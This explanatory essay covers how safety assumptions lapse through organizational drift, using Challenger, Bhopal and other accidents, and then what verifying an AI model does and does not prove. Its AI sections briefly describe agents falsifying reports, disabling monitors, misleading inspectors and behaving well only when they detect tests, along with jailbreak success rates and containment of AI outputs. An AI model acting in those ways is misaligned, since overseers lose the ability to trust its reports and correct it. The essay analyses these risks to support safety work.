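Every contract's guarantee is conditional on its assumptions. If a contract assumes that the flow from a pump stays within a limit, an engineer can measure the flow or fit a narrower pipe to keep it within that limit. If a contract assumes that a hotel will honour a family's booking, whether the assumption holds depends on the hotel's habits, its incentives and the law. Writing the assumption into the contract can give the family someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't guarantee them a room.

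Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer within a certain time. Suppose engineers had proved that the 737 MAX stays controllable if the crew reacts within four seconds. Boeing would then have known what to test, but not how quickly crews would react.

People may also behave differently because of the guarantee. A supervisor who knows that software blocks excessive refunds may start approving requests without reading them, which makes the contract's assumption of careful approval less reliable. Step-by-step reasoning can handle a thermometer and a computer that rely on each other because both have specifications that engineers can verify, but no such specification exists for the supervisor.

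Engineers can sometimes replace an assumption about people with a mechanism. Because the Airlock holds the passport, the family does not have to assume that the travel agency will be discreet. Where no mechanism is available, engineers can specify abnormal cases for people and institutions, as Rushby does for failed components. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that a contract allow an acceptable way to continue or stop after every outcome beyond the parties' control. A travel contract could promise a room if the hotel honors the booking and a refund of the agency's fee if the hotel cancels. The refund depends on further assumptions, such as a working payment service, and somebody has to keep checking them because they can become false long after the parties sign.

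## How organizations drift toward unsafe operation

Assumptions often become false gradually. Drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice toward unsafe operation through steps that each look reasonable. For example, people skip a check on a busy day, nothing goes wrong, and they skip it again.

Suppose the managers of the small plant want larger batches. The controller closes the valve at a mark that leaves room for 40 litres below the rim, and the old pump delivers another 20 litres while the valve closes. Each year the managers raise the mark a little, which adds 6 litres to every batch.

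| Year | Room below the rim (litres) | Inflow while the valve closes (litres) | Spill (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 34 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

By the fourth year, the managers have three years of accurate evidence that raising the mark is harmless, but all of it comes from marks lower than the fourth year's.

### Three boundaries

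Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organization goes broke if work crosses the first, the workload is more than people will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is unsafe if it crosses the third. No instruction covers every detail, so people have a lot of freedom inside the space and keep trying slightly different ways of doing the job. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

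Managers press for lower costs, which pushes work away from the economic boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which pushes it away from the workload boundary. Together these pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary, whereas random movement alone would not take it in any particular direction. If people cross the safety boundary and cannot get back, an accident may follow.

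Managers see the accounts every month and workers know when they are tired, but the safety boundary is much harder to see. Rasmussen argues that layers of protection can hide it further. When several defences guard against the same accident, losing one has no immediate effect, so nobody may notice. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people in separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Rasmussen thinks none of them could easily have seen how their decisions combined.

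He also doubts that broken rules explain much about accidents. Workers almost never follow written procedures to the letter, and civil servants can stage a kind of strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, even if everyone had been breaking it for years.

Rasmussen considers three remedies. An organization can widen the safety margin, but people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. It can run safety campaigns, which counter the pressure to save money only while they last. He prefers the third remedy, which is to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. In the small plant, a display of the room left after each filling would have shown 20, 14, 8 and then 2 litres before the first spill.

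Rasmussen's model explains the direction of drift better than it explains how competent people come to accept each step. Diane Vaughan, Scott Snook and Sidney Dekker each explain that acceptance differently.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

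A presidential commission described managers who had broken rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that three of the most controversial violations had in fact followed NASA's rules. For example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 after serious O-ring damage, and a manager waived it before every later flight. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review, but the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

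Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found that people had repeated the same five steps:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as eroded O-rings on a returned booster.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage officials had accepted became the precedent for judging the next flight. The limit on acceptable damage therefore moved a little at a time, and people at NASA did not notice how far it had moved in total. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared many of the analyses that supported accepting the damage.

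The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. After engineers made a repair in response to damage, several flights would return with none. Some damage seemed to come from conditions that were unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that people expected it. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank cost a lot of money and an eroded O-ring did not.

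NASA had a four-level review before each launch to catch mistakes. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the risk assessment had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the ambiguities. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the damage and nobody had to hide it, but senior people relied on their subordinates' judgment of how serious it was.

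Her account suggests comparing each result with the original standard as well as with the last accepted result. In the small plant, a figure 6 litres below last year's sounds harmless, but it should worry someone if it is also 18 litres less than the engineers allowed for.

### The Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook explains the accident partly by practical drift, which he defines as the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure.

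In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several mismatches between the helicopter pilots and the fighter pilots. A written order required fighters to check the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters often flew to a town just inside the zone, so officials had exempted them from this rule, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. On the day of the accident, the helicopters entered about an hour before the fighters, whose pilots had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be there.

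The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for flights on the way to the zone, a practice the operation's commander had heard described as a safety measure. They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had orders to turn off anti-jamming when they spoke to certain types of aircraft, but Black Hawks were not on the list. The helicopters were transmitting identification code 42, while the fighter pilots expected 52 inside the zone. The lead pilot flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks, which did not appear in any of the Black Hawk pictures from his training.

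At NASA, one organization repeatedly discussed the same damage. Over Iraq, the helicopter and fighter pilots each had a way of working that seemed fine on an ordinary day, and the danger arose when the two groups met. A review of the helicopter unit alone might have found little wrong. Bringing both groups together and asking what each expected the other to do would have been more useful. In October 1993, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but the army installed new radios only after the accident.

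Drift is only part of the explanation. The exemption was official, and the written order itself contained the gap in the radio instructions. The rules also required the lead pilot to report the unidentified aircraft to the commander on the control plane and wait for approval to fire, but the pilot didn't do this. A component may have failed too. A second identification signal, which all allied aircraft were supposed to send, registered correctly for only about a second, and investigators never fully explained why.

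### Dekker's drift into failure

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker is best known for applying the idea of drift to Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A large screw moved the stabilizer on the aircraft's tail, and the threads of its nut had worn away for lack of grease. The aircraft was derived from the DC-9, which entered service in the 1960s with a recommended interval between greasings of 300 to 350 flight hours. Over the years the airline extended its interval in steps, with the FAA's approval, to about 2,550 hours.

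Each longer interval became the written procedure, so a mechanic who followed the schedule was in compliance. An audit comparing practice with procedure might reveal the kind of drift Snook describes, but it would have found no difference here. This drift also didn't require anyone to repeatedly see damage and accept it, as people did at NASA. Dekker attributes drift to the whole network of manufacturers, airlines and regulators, whose members each make small decisions that are sensible locally. Someone would have to add up all the extensions and compare the total with the original engineering analysis to detect the drift.

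Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, traces the concept of drift into failure to Rasmussen's idea of migration toward the boundary. Dekker's account is the broadest of the three, so it fits more accidents but is harder to prove wrong.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant was losing money, and the company had ordered it to cut costs without considering how the cuts might affect safety. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes what had happened to the plant's defences by then.

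| Defence | Condition before the accident |
|---|---|
| Never filling the tanks more than half full | Staff did not follow the rule |
| Refrigeration to keep the chemical cool | Off, probably to save money |
| High-temperature alarm | Staff had raised the temperature at which it sounded |
| Valves and gauges | Valves leaked, and gauges were often wrong or out of order |
| Gas scrubber and flare tower | Inoperable or inadequate, according to an audit two years earlier |
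| Trained staff on every shift | Critical jobs stayed empty when someone called in sick |

Some of these losses were connected. When the refrigeration was shut off to save money, staff raised the alarm temperature to match the warmer tanks, so one decision removed both the cooling and the early warning that cooling was needed. Counting the two as independent layers of protection would have been misleading.

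The leak started after a worker washed out some pipes without inserting a metal disc that should have sealed them off. Leveson argues that even with the disc in place, something else would have set off an accident. A similar leak at the plant a year earlier, which killed one person, gives this some support, although nobody can show that another disaster was certain.

Before the accident at Bhopal, auditors had recorded most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

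### What drift does to a verified margin

Suppose an engineer had proved that the small plant never overflows as long as the mark leaves room for 40 litres. Raising the mark or buying the bigger pump would leave the proof valid, but it would no longer apply to the tank. Rereading the proof would not reveal the problem, just as rereading Shell's 1977 test would not have revealed that the catalyst at Moerdijk had changed.

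A large system depends on many such assumptions. Suppose a proof needs 20 of them, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming false in any year, independently of the others. If nobody restores the ones that lapse, the chance that all 20 still hold after five years is

(0.98^20)^5 = 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percent. On average, about two of the 20 will have lapsed. The 2 percent is invented, and a lapsed assumption doesn't always lead to an accident, since the plant may have room to spare. But even a small yearly rate adds up quickly across many assumptions.

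Regular checks help a lot. If engineers check all 20 assumptions once a year and restore every one that has lapsed, the plant starts each year with all of them true. The chance that all 20 still hold at the end of the year is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, however old the plant is.

Independence is doubtful, because the same budget cut can affect maintenance, training and staffing together. Suppose instead that money is short in one year out of five, at random. Each assumption has a 10 percent chance of lapsing in a lean year and no chance in a normal one, so the average is still 2 percent. The chance that all 20 survive a year is now

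0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.824,

and the chance that they survive five years is 0.824^5, or about 38 percent.

This is better than 13 percent because the lapses are concentrated in fewer years. But if three particular defences guard against the same accident and lapse independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.02^3, or 8 in a million. With lean years it is 0.2 × 0.1^3, or 200 in a million, 25 times higher. So the simple calculation can underestimate the chance that every defence still holds, and greatly underestimate the chance of losing several together, as happened at Bhopal.

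### Watching the assumptions

Many companies look for rising risk by tracking general measures such as the number of leaks or overdue repairs. Leveson wrote in 2026 that counting leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major process accidents of recent decades. Collecting more metrics isn't enough either. Just before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, its managers were collecting 600 metrics a month, and Leveson reports that none of them helped predict the loss.

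She would watch the system's own safety assumptions instead. In her terms, a leading indicator is a warning sign that one of them has failed or is becoming weaker. Engineers can find the assumptions through a hazard analysis such as STPA and then protect them in four ways, which the small plant can illustrate:

- **Shaping actions** keep an assumption true. A narrow pipe could prevent the flow from exceeding 20 litres a second, whatever pump the plant buys.
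- **Hedging actions** prepare for an assumption to fail. A wall around the tank could contain a spill.
- **Signposts** are expected changes that call for a planned response. An order for a new pump could trigger a fresh calculation.
- **Assumption checking** looks for changes that nobody planned. A technician could measure the room below the rim every month.

For every indicator, the organization writes down the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The plant might require the technician to measure the free space on the first of each month and stop all filling if it is below 40 litres. Leveson wants organizations to choose the response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. She also suggests that an independent group may need to do the job instead of managers with deadlines to meet.

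Some assumptions are purely technical. TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, was designed for aircraft flying at up to 600 knots, so two could approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. Its designers also assumed a maximum traffic density for the next 20 years. If aircraft become faster or the sky more crowded, engineers have to redo the calculations.

Some of the assumptions that safety depends on are about people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. The designers of the safety arrangements had assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, and that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, if it contradicted a controller. For some time before the collision, the Swiss control centre had not kept two controllers on duty at night. The airline involved had gone a long time without providing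 the training, and apparently nobody was checking. Both problems would have been easy to discover.

Software can do some of the monitoring. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) proposes recording safety thresholds in contracts and comparing them with data from the working system. This should work better for monitoring a valve's closing time than for monitoring how carefully a supervisor approves requests.

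The results of a check also have to reach the people who make decisions. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had a second O-ring as a backup. Many years before the Challenger accident, tests had disproved the assumption that the two rings would fail independently. According to Leveson, nobody entered this finding in the database at the NASA centre where the launch decision was made.

Someone still has to choose which assumptions to watch, and Leveson distrusts probability estimates here too. For example, Boeing assumed that one problem with the 787's batteries would occur once in 10 million flight hours, and it occurred twice in the first 52,000. She would include all assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's life and rank them by how much harm their failure could cause.

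Sorting assumptions into "plausible" and "implausible" still requires judgments of likelihood, as Leveson acknowledges. She leaves out the possibility of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, for instance, because it is extremely improbable. This sorting involves less false precision than calculating a probability, but people can still judge a real danger implausible, as Shell's staff would have done with the Moerdijk explosion.

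### Is drift only visible in hindsight?

An investigator who already knows that an accident happened also knows which details to pick out. The shuttle had more than 700 parts in the same category of seriousness as the booster joints, and the engineering charts used the words "acceptable risk" for other parts too. Judging how unusual the O-rings were would require counting the other accepted problems that grew in the same way but never destroyed a shuttle.

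Researchers rarely study organizations that drift without having an accident. Suppose investigators find drift at nine out of ten plants that exploded. If nine out of ten plants that never exploded had drifted just as far, drift would be useless for predicting explosions. This is a serious worry under Rasmussen's model, in which cost pressure is expected to move nearly every competitive organization toward the boundary of safe operation.

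Defenders can reply that people sometimes recorded the drift beforehand. The Bhopal auditors wrote their report two years before the disaster, and the helicopter pilots complained six months before the shootdown. Vaughan tried to limit hindsight by working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and asking what each decision had meant to the people who made it. That method led her to a different explanation from the one she had expected.

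Vaughan's theory had the nearest thing to a second test in 2003, seven years after she published her book on Challenger. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven astronauts. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept it as shuttles kept returning safely. In *System Effects*, Vaughan found the same pattern of decisions as before Challenger, with the same kinds of mixed and routine warnings.

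NASA had made reforms after Challenger, but some were incomplete and others did not last. The presidential commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each centre were still funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. Later White House and congressional decisions about NASA's budget undermined other improvements.

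The Columbia accident makes the theory more convincing, but it was not an independent test. It involved the same organization, and Vaughan worked on the staff of the accident investigation board, which compared its evidence directly with her findings on Challenger. NASA did not normalize every problem, since it stopped flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct.

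A different challenge comes from research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flight operations. The report of a 1989 World Bank workshop describes such organizations as working efficiently and safely near the boundary of safety.

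If that is right, pressure doesn't have to end in disaster. But the finding is compatible with Rasmussen's model, since he recommended teaching people to recognize the boundary and work near it. The research also has a selection problem, because researchers chose these organizations for their good records. A drifting organization can also have a good record until its first accident. The shuttle programme completed 24 flights without losing a crew before it lost Challenger.

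There is little evidence that monitoring assumptions prevents accidents. Leveson reports a trial by Dokas and colleagues at a drinking water plant, where an extension of STPA produced 43 warning signs. Staff already used six of them, and the managers thought 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system, but the trial did not test whether the water became safer. Leveson also applied an early version of her approach to NASA's management and found 250 risks, most of which did not need continual monitoring. She calls her own experience of recording the assumptions behind TCAS anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

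None of these studies measures how quickly assumptions lapse, so the 2 percent in the calculation remains a guess. Researchers could estimate the rate by recording the safety assumptions at many similar plants, checking them every year and publishing the results whether or not anything went wrong. Since major accidents are rare, they would probably also have to count near misses to learn whether the plants with the most lapsed assumptions were the most dangerous.

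## What verifying an AI model does and does not establish

Suppose the small plant buys an AI model, a program trained on data, to choose the mark at which the controller closes the valve for each batch. A higher mark makes a bigger batch but leaves less room below the rim. The supplier has proved that the model leaves at least 40 litres of room, whatever order it receives. That makes it a verified model, one proved to satisfy a stated specification under stated assumptions. The managers conclude that the model is safe.

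The old pump causes no problems, but with the bigger one up to 20 litres can spill, even though the supplier's proof is still correct.

The argument against the managers' conclusion has three premises:

1. Verification establishes that a model satisfies a specification under stated assumptions.
2. Whether an output contributes to a loss depends on the system that uses it.
3. A specification loose enough to allow useful outputs also allows some that contribute to losses in some system.

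If these premises are true, a verified model can still contribute to a loss, so "verified" does not imply "safe". The model may still be safe in a particular plant, and engineers can sometimes prove that by combining its contract with those of the pump and the valve.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about verification is true by definition, but specifications differ in how much of the world they cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) distinguishes specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. For example, "the model leaves at least 40 litres" is about an output, whereas "no liquid passes the rim" is about an outcome. Even a proof about software alone applies to a description of the software. In *Containment Verification* (2026), the theorem about an AI agent's actions covers a model of the program, not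 the running code.

The premise that losses depend on the system has exceptions. A detonator that goes off when dropped is dangerous almost anywhere, and sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A developer can therefore forbid such outputs without knowing who will use the model.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about useful outputs. The plant's valve takes two seconds to close, so leaving 40 litres of space in the tank is enough for any pump up to 20 litres a second, and leaving 60 is enough for any pump up to 30. But somebody can always fit a faster pump, so a model that was safe with every possible pump would have to leave the tank empty.

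More generally, write S for the outputs that the specification allows and Hₖ for the outputs that would be hazardous in system k. For the model's outputs to be safe everywhere,

S ∩ Hₖ = ∅ for every k.

If every useful output belongs to at least one Hₖ, then S contains nothing useful. Refusing to answer isn't safe everywhere either, because withholding an action can be hazardous, as when a train's doors stay shut during a fire.

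The supplier can get around this by giving the model the pump's flow rate as an input and proving that the model always leaves twice that many litres. The model can then make big batches with a slow pump and smaller ones with a fast pump. So the premise can fail when a model receives all the relevant facts about the system around it. The proof now assumes that somebody will enter the new flow rate when the plant changes its pump.

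### Is safety ever a property of a model?

People who want to misuse a model have good reason to withhold facts that would reveal the misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue mainly from cases of misuse, from fraud to cheating on homework. Their best example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a dangerous link. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the danger is in the linked web page, which is not in the model's input. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary marketing emails.

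Similarly, someone could use a model that never states a falsehood to spread disinformation, by adding misleading context to its accurate summaries of news stories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also look for suspicious accounts, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because one account may have sent hundreds.

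Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions to their argument, including abusive images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They think it applies less strongly to problems other than misuse, such as accidents and bias. They also accept that studying the model alone makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on its wrong answers.

Some AI agents can now open web pages, so an agent asked to send a phishing email could inspect the link first. The example still holds in a weaker form, because a fraudster can ask for the text alone and add the link later.

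Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *Jural Networks* in May 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property. He argues that changing the model directly is sometimes a good way to improve safety, while other measures belong in the surrounding system. Developers have to work out which approach is best in each case, and a blanket rule against either doesn't help them.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask what someone has to know to judge whether a use is safe, and they say explicitly that training models to refuse is not useless. O'Keefe asks where to make the repair. The repair can belong inside one component even when people can see the need for it only by understanding the whole system, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

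Narayanan and Kapoor's title understates how much the model matters, because a more capable model can make the same setting more dangerous. In 2024 they reported that openly released models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws, compared with existing tools. By May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's plan for a British research programme, cited AI's growing ability to attack computers as a reason to concentrate on cybersecurity.

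### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have begun to describe this division of labour. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen an application, such as testing whether it can help make weapons or evade human control. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because frail residents may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot before maintenance staff approach.

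The results of upstream tests are hard to interpret without knowing the context in which the model will be used. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, called jailbreaks, succeeded at rates in the tens of percent, whereas a traditional target might be one unsafe failure in a million hours. Whether that is unacceptable depends on the use. If a jailbreak works one time in five, a public service that receives 1,000 attempts a day will produce 200 harmful answers a day, while an internal tool that receives one attempt a year will produce one every five years.

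The car industry already has a procedure for assessing a part as a "safety element out of context", before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. One of the three engineers advised on such a part, a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, two at the back, or one for every wheel, and the team had to consider all the arrangements, which was harder than analysing a single car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

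McDermid and colleagues also doubt a proposal to use one AI model to establish that another is safe. Suppose each model misses one dangerous output in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same output in one case out of 10,000. But if similar training makes the second model miss half of what the first one misses, both miss one in 200.

McDermid and colleagues give upstream work a role in their proposed safety case. The argument about a general-purpose model supports an argument about the model adapted for one purpose, which in turn supports an argument about the whole system. Upstream tests could supply a list of typical ways models go wrong, and downstream engineers could ask what each would mean in their application. For example, models often do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, so a team planning to use a self-driving car in Germany after training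 it in France would check whether German road signs differ in meaning or size. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and nobody has yet shown that it finds hazards other methods miss.

Kroll and colleagues are more critical of upstream work. They classify robustness to altered inputs and good scores on benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment (behaving as people intend) as properties of a component, which are not enough to establish that a system is safe. Treating a large model as one component can also hide the data and many human decisions that went into it. Kroll and colleagues add that even validation, which checks whether engineers built the right thing, usually compares components with specifications and can miss what happens when people use the whole system.

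### When the component is an agent

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" because they think it distracts people from how actual systems cause harm. The best reply is that a capable AI agent is more like a controller than a valve. It has its own goal and process model, and it carries its tendencies from one system to the next.

An agent that tends to falsify its reports when a task goes badly would be dangerous in a refinery, a hospital or a bank, because all three would use those reports as feedback. Disabling monitors is dangerous almost everywhere for the same reason. Unlike a worn valve, an agent might also deliberately mislead the people who inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the possibility that a system recognizes features found only in tests and behaves well only when they are present. Test results would then be a poor guide to how it behaves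 in use.

There is good reason to study agents' dispositions before anyone chooses an application, but the findings are better grounds for rejecting an agent with bad dispositions than for trusting one with good dispositions. The operators at Shell's Moerdijk plant wanted to restart the unit safely, but they had a false belief about ethylbenzene. Similarly, an honest agent with the wrong flow rate for a pump would report the wrong safety margin. Some dispositions are also good only in certain settings. Prompt obedience is useful when an operator orders an emergency stop, but harmful when a thief is using the operator's account.

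Still, a good disposition in an AI controller contributes more to safety than a good valve does, because a controller can make up for mistakes elsewhere in the system. An agent that investigates surprising readings might notice that a tank is filling three times as fast as expected and stop the pump. Engineers value experienced human operators for the same reason, even though people make mistakes.

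Verifying such dispositions is much harder than verifying a limit of 40 litres. For instance, proving that a model never gives advice it believes to be harmful would first require a reliable way to find out what it believes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this difficult for models whose internal workings nobody understands.

### Putting the world inside the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove things about outcomes instead. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

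- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the small plant, the world model would include the pump, the valve and the tank, and the specification would be that the tank never overflows.

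Extending the proof from the model to more of the system addresses the objection that losses depend on the whole system. It also makes some specifications easier to write. Engineers struggle to define correct behaviour for a program that recognizes objects, but they can define what counts as a collision for the whole car.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing every action a person might take, without estimating how likely each one is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For the 737 MAX, engineers could have allowed the pilots' reaction time to be anything from one to fifteen seconds. If the aircraft couldn't survive a ten-second delay, the proof would have failed and Boeing would have had to change the design. But engineers need evidence about real pilots to decide where to limit the list, because no aircraft would pass if pilots could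 do anything, including fly into a mountain.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that engineers have proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a plan of 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, and an estimate can easily leave out an interaction that nobody has imagined.

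A critic might object that the world is too complicated to model well enough for such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one working plan, which it can adjust along the way, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

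Recent evidence suggests that accuracy is the difficult part. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote world models for games and for more open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. An exact match is a strict standard, so some of the differences may be harmless. But the paper also reports errors such as extra options in a game and missing stakeholders in an open-ended situation. Such errors change the safety calculation, so even a flawless proof can give the wrong answer.

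As *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out, somebody still has to check a world model against reality even if it was trained on data. The gap between model and world almost disappears when a computer checks a proof in formal mathematics, is fairly narrow in chip design, and is much wider where people are involved.

Dalrymple and colleagues plan for world models to be wrong. While the AI operates, software would compare what happens with what the world model predicts. If the two disagree, a simpler, trusted controller would take over, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. Engineers could also approve the AI for a limited period and shut it down unless they verify it again. These measures are among the best parts of the proposal because they deal with assumptions that stop being true after the proof is finished.

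### What became of the programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it produces.

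AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and general models seemed likely to acquire most of the skills needed for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he therefore cancelled the funding for a team to train specialized AI. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for training into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to its web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

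ARIA says it changed its focus because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, and doesn't claim that world models failed. But the new focus suits formal proof better, because software has clearer boundaries than a hospital or a power grid. There is also a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices.

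The programme seeks proofs about the small programs a large AI model writes, rather than a proof that the model itself is safe. In a 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium inside a containment vessel. The AI writes a small program and proves that it meets certain criteria, and people take out only the program. Even with that proof, the program still has to work in a plant or a bank. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have.

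Dalrymple has since turned to research on cultivating wisdom in AI systems themselves, an approach closer to the view that an agent's dispositions matter most.

### What a defensible claim contains

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a safety claim state where it applies, what threats it covers, for how long, and which version somebody tested. Leveson's advice on monitoring assumptions suggests adding who is responsible for each one. For the model that chooses the mark, the claim might look like this:

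| Part of the claim | Small plant |
|---|---|
| Property | The liquid never passes the rim when version 3 of the model chooses the mark |
| Assumptions | The pump delivers at most 19 litres a second, the valve closes within two seconds, the sensor never reads low, and nobody tampers with the controls |
| Who maintains them | The chief engineer approves every new pump, a technician tests the valve and sensor monthly, and the security manager controls access |
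| When the claim lapses | When anyone changes the model, pump, valve, sensor or controller, when a test fails or is overdue, and in any case after a year |

The limit is 19 litres a second because the controller can take a tenth of a second to send its command. Liquid can therefore flow for up to 2.1 seconds, which at 19 litres a second comes to just under 40 litres. At 20 litres a second, as much as 2 litres could spill.

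The expiry date guards against unannounced changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles of safe testing. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the test result may no longer apply, even though nobody has altered the car.

The developer of a general-purpose model can complete only part of such a table. It can state what it has proved about a version of the model and under what conditions, but it doesn't know which pump a customer will buy or who will test the valve. Each customer has to fill in the rest for its own system.

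## AI models inside organizations and public institutions

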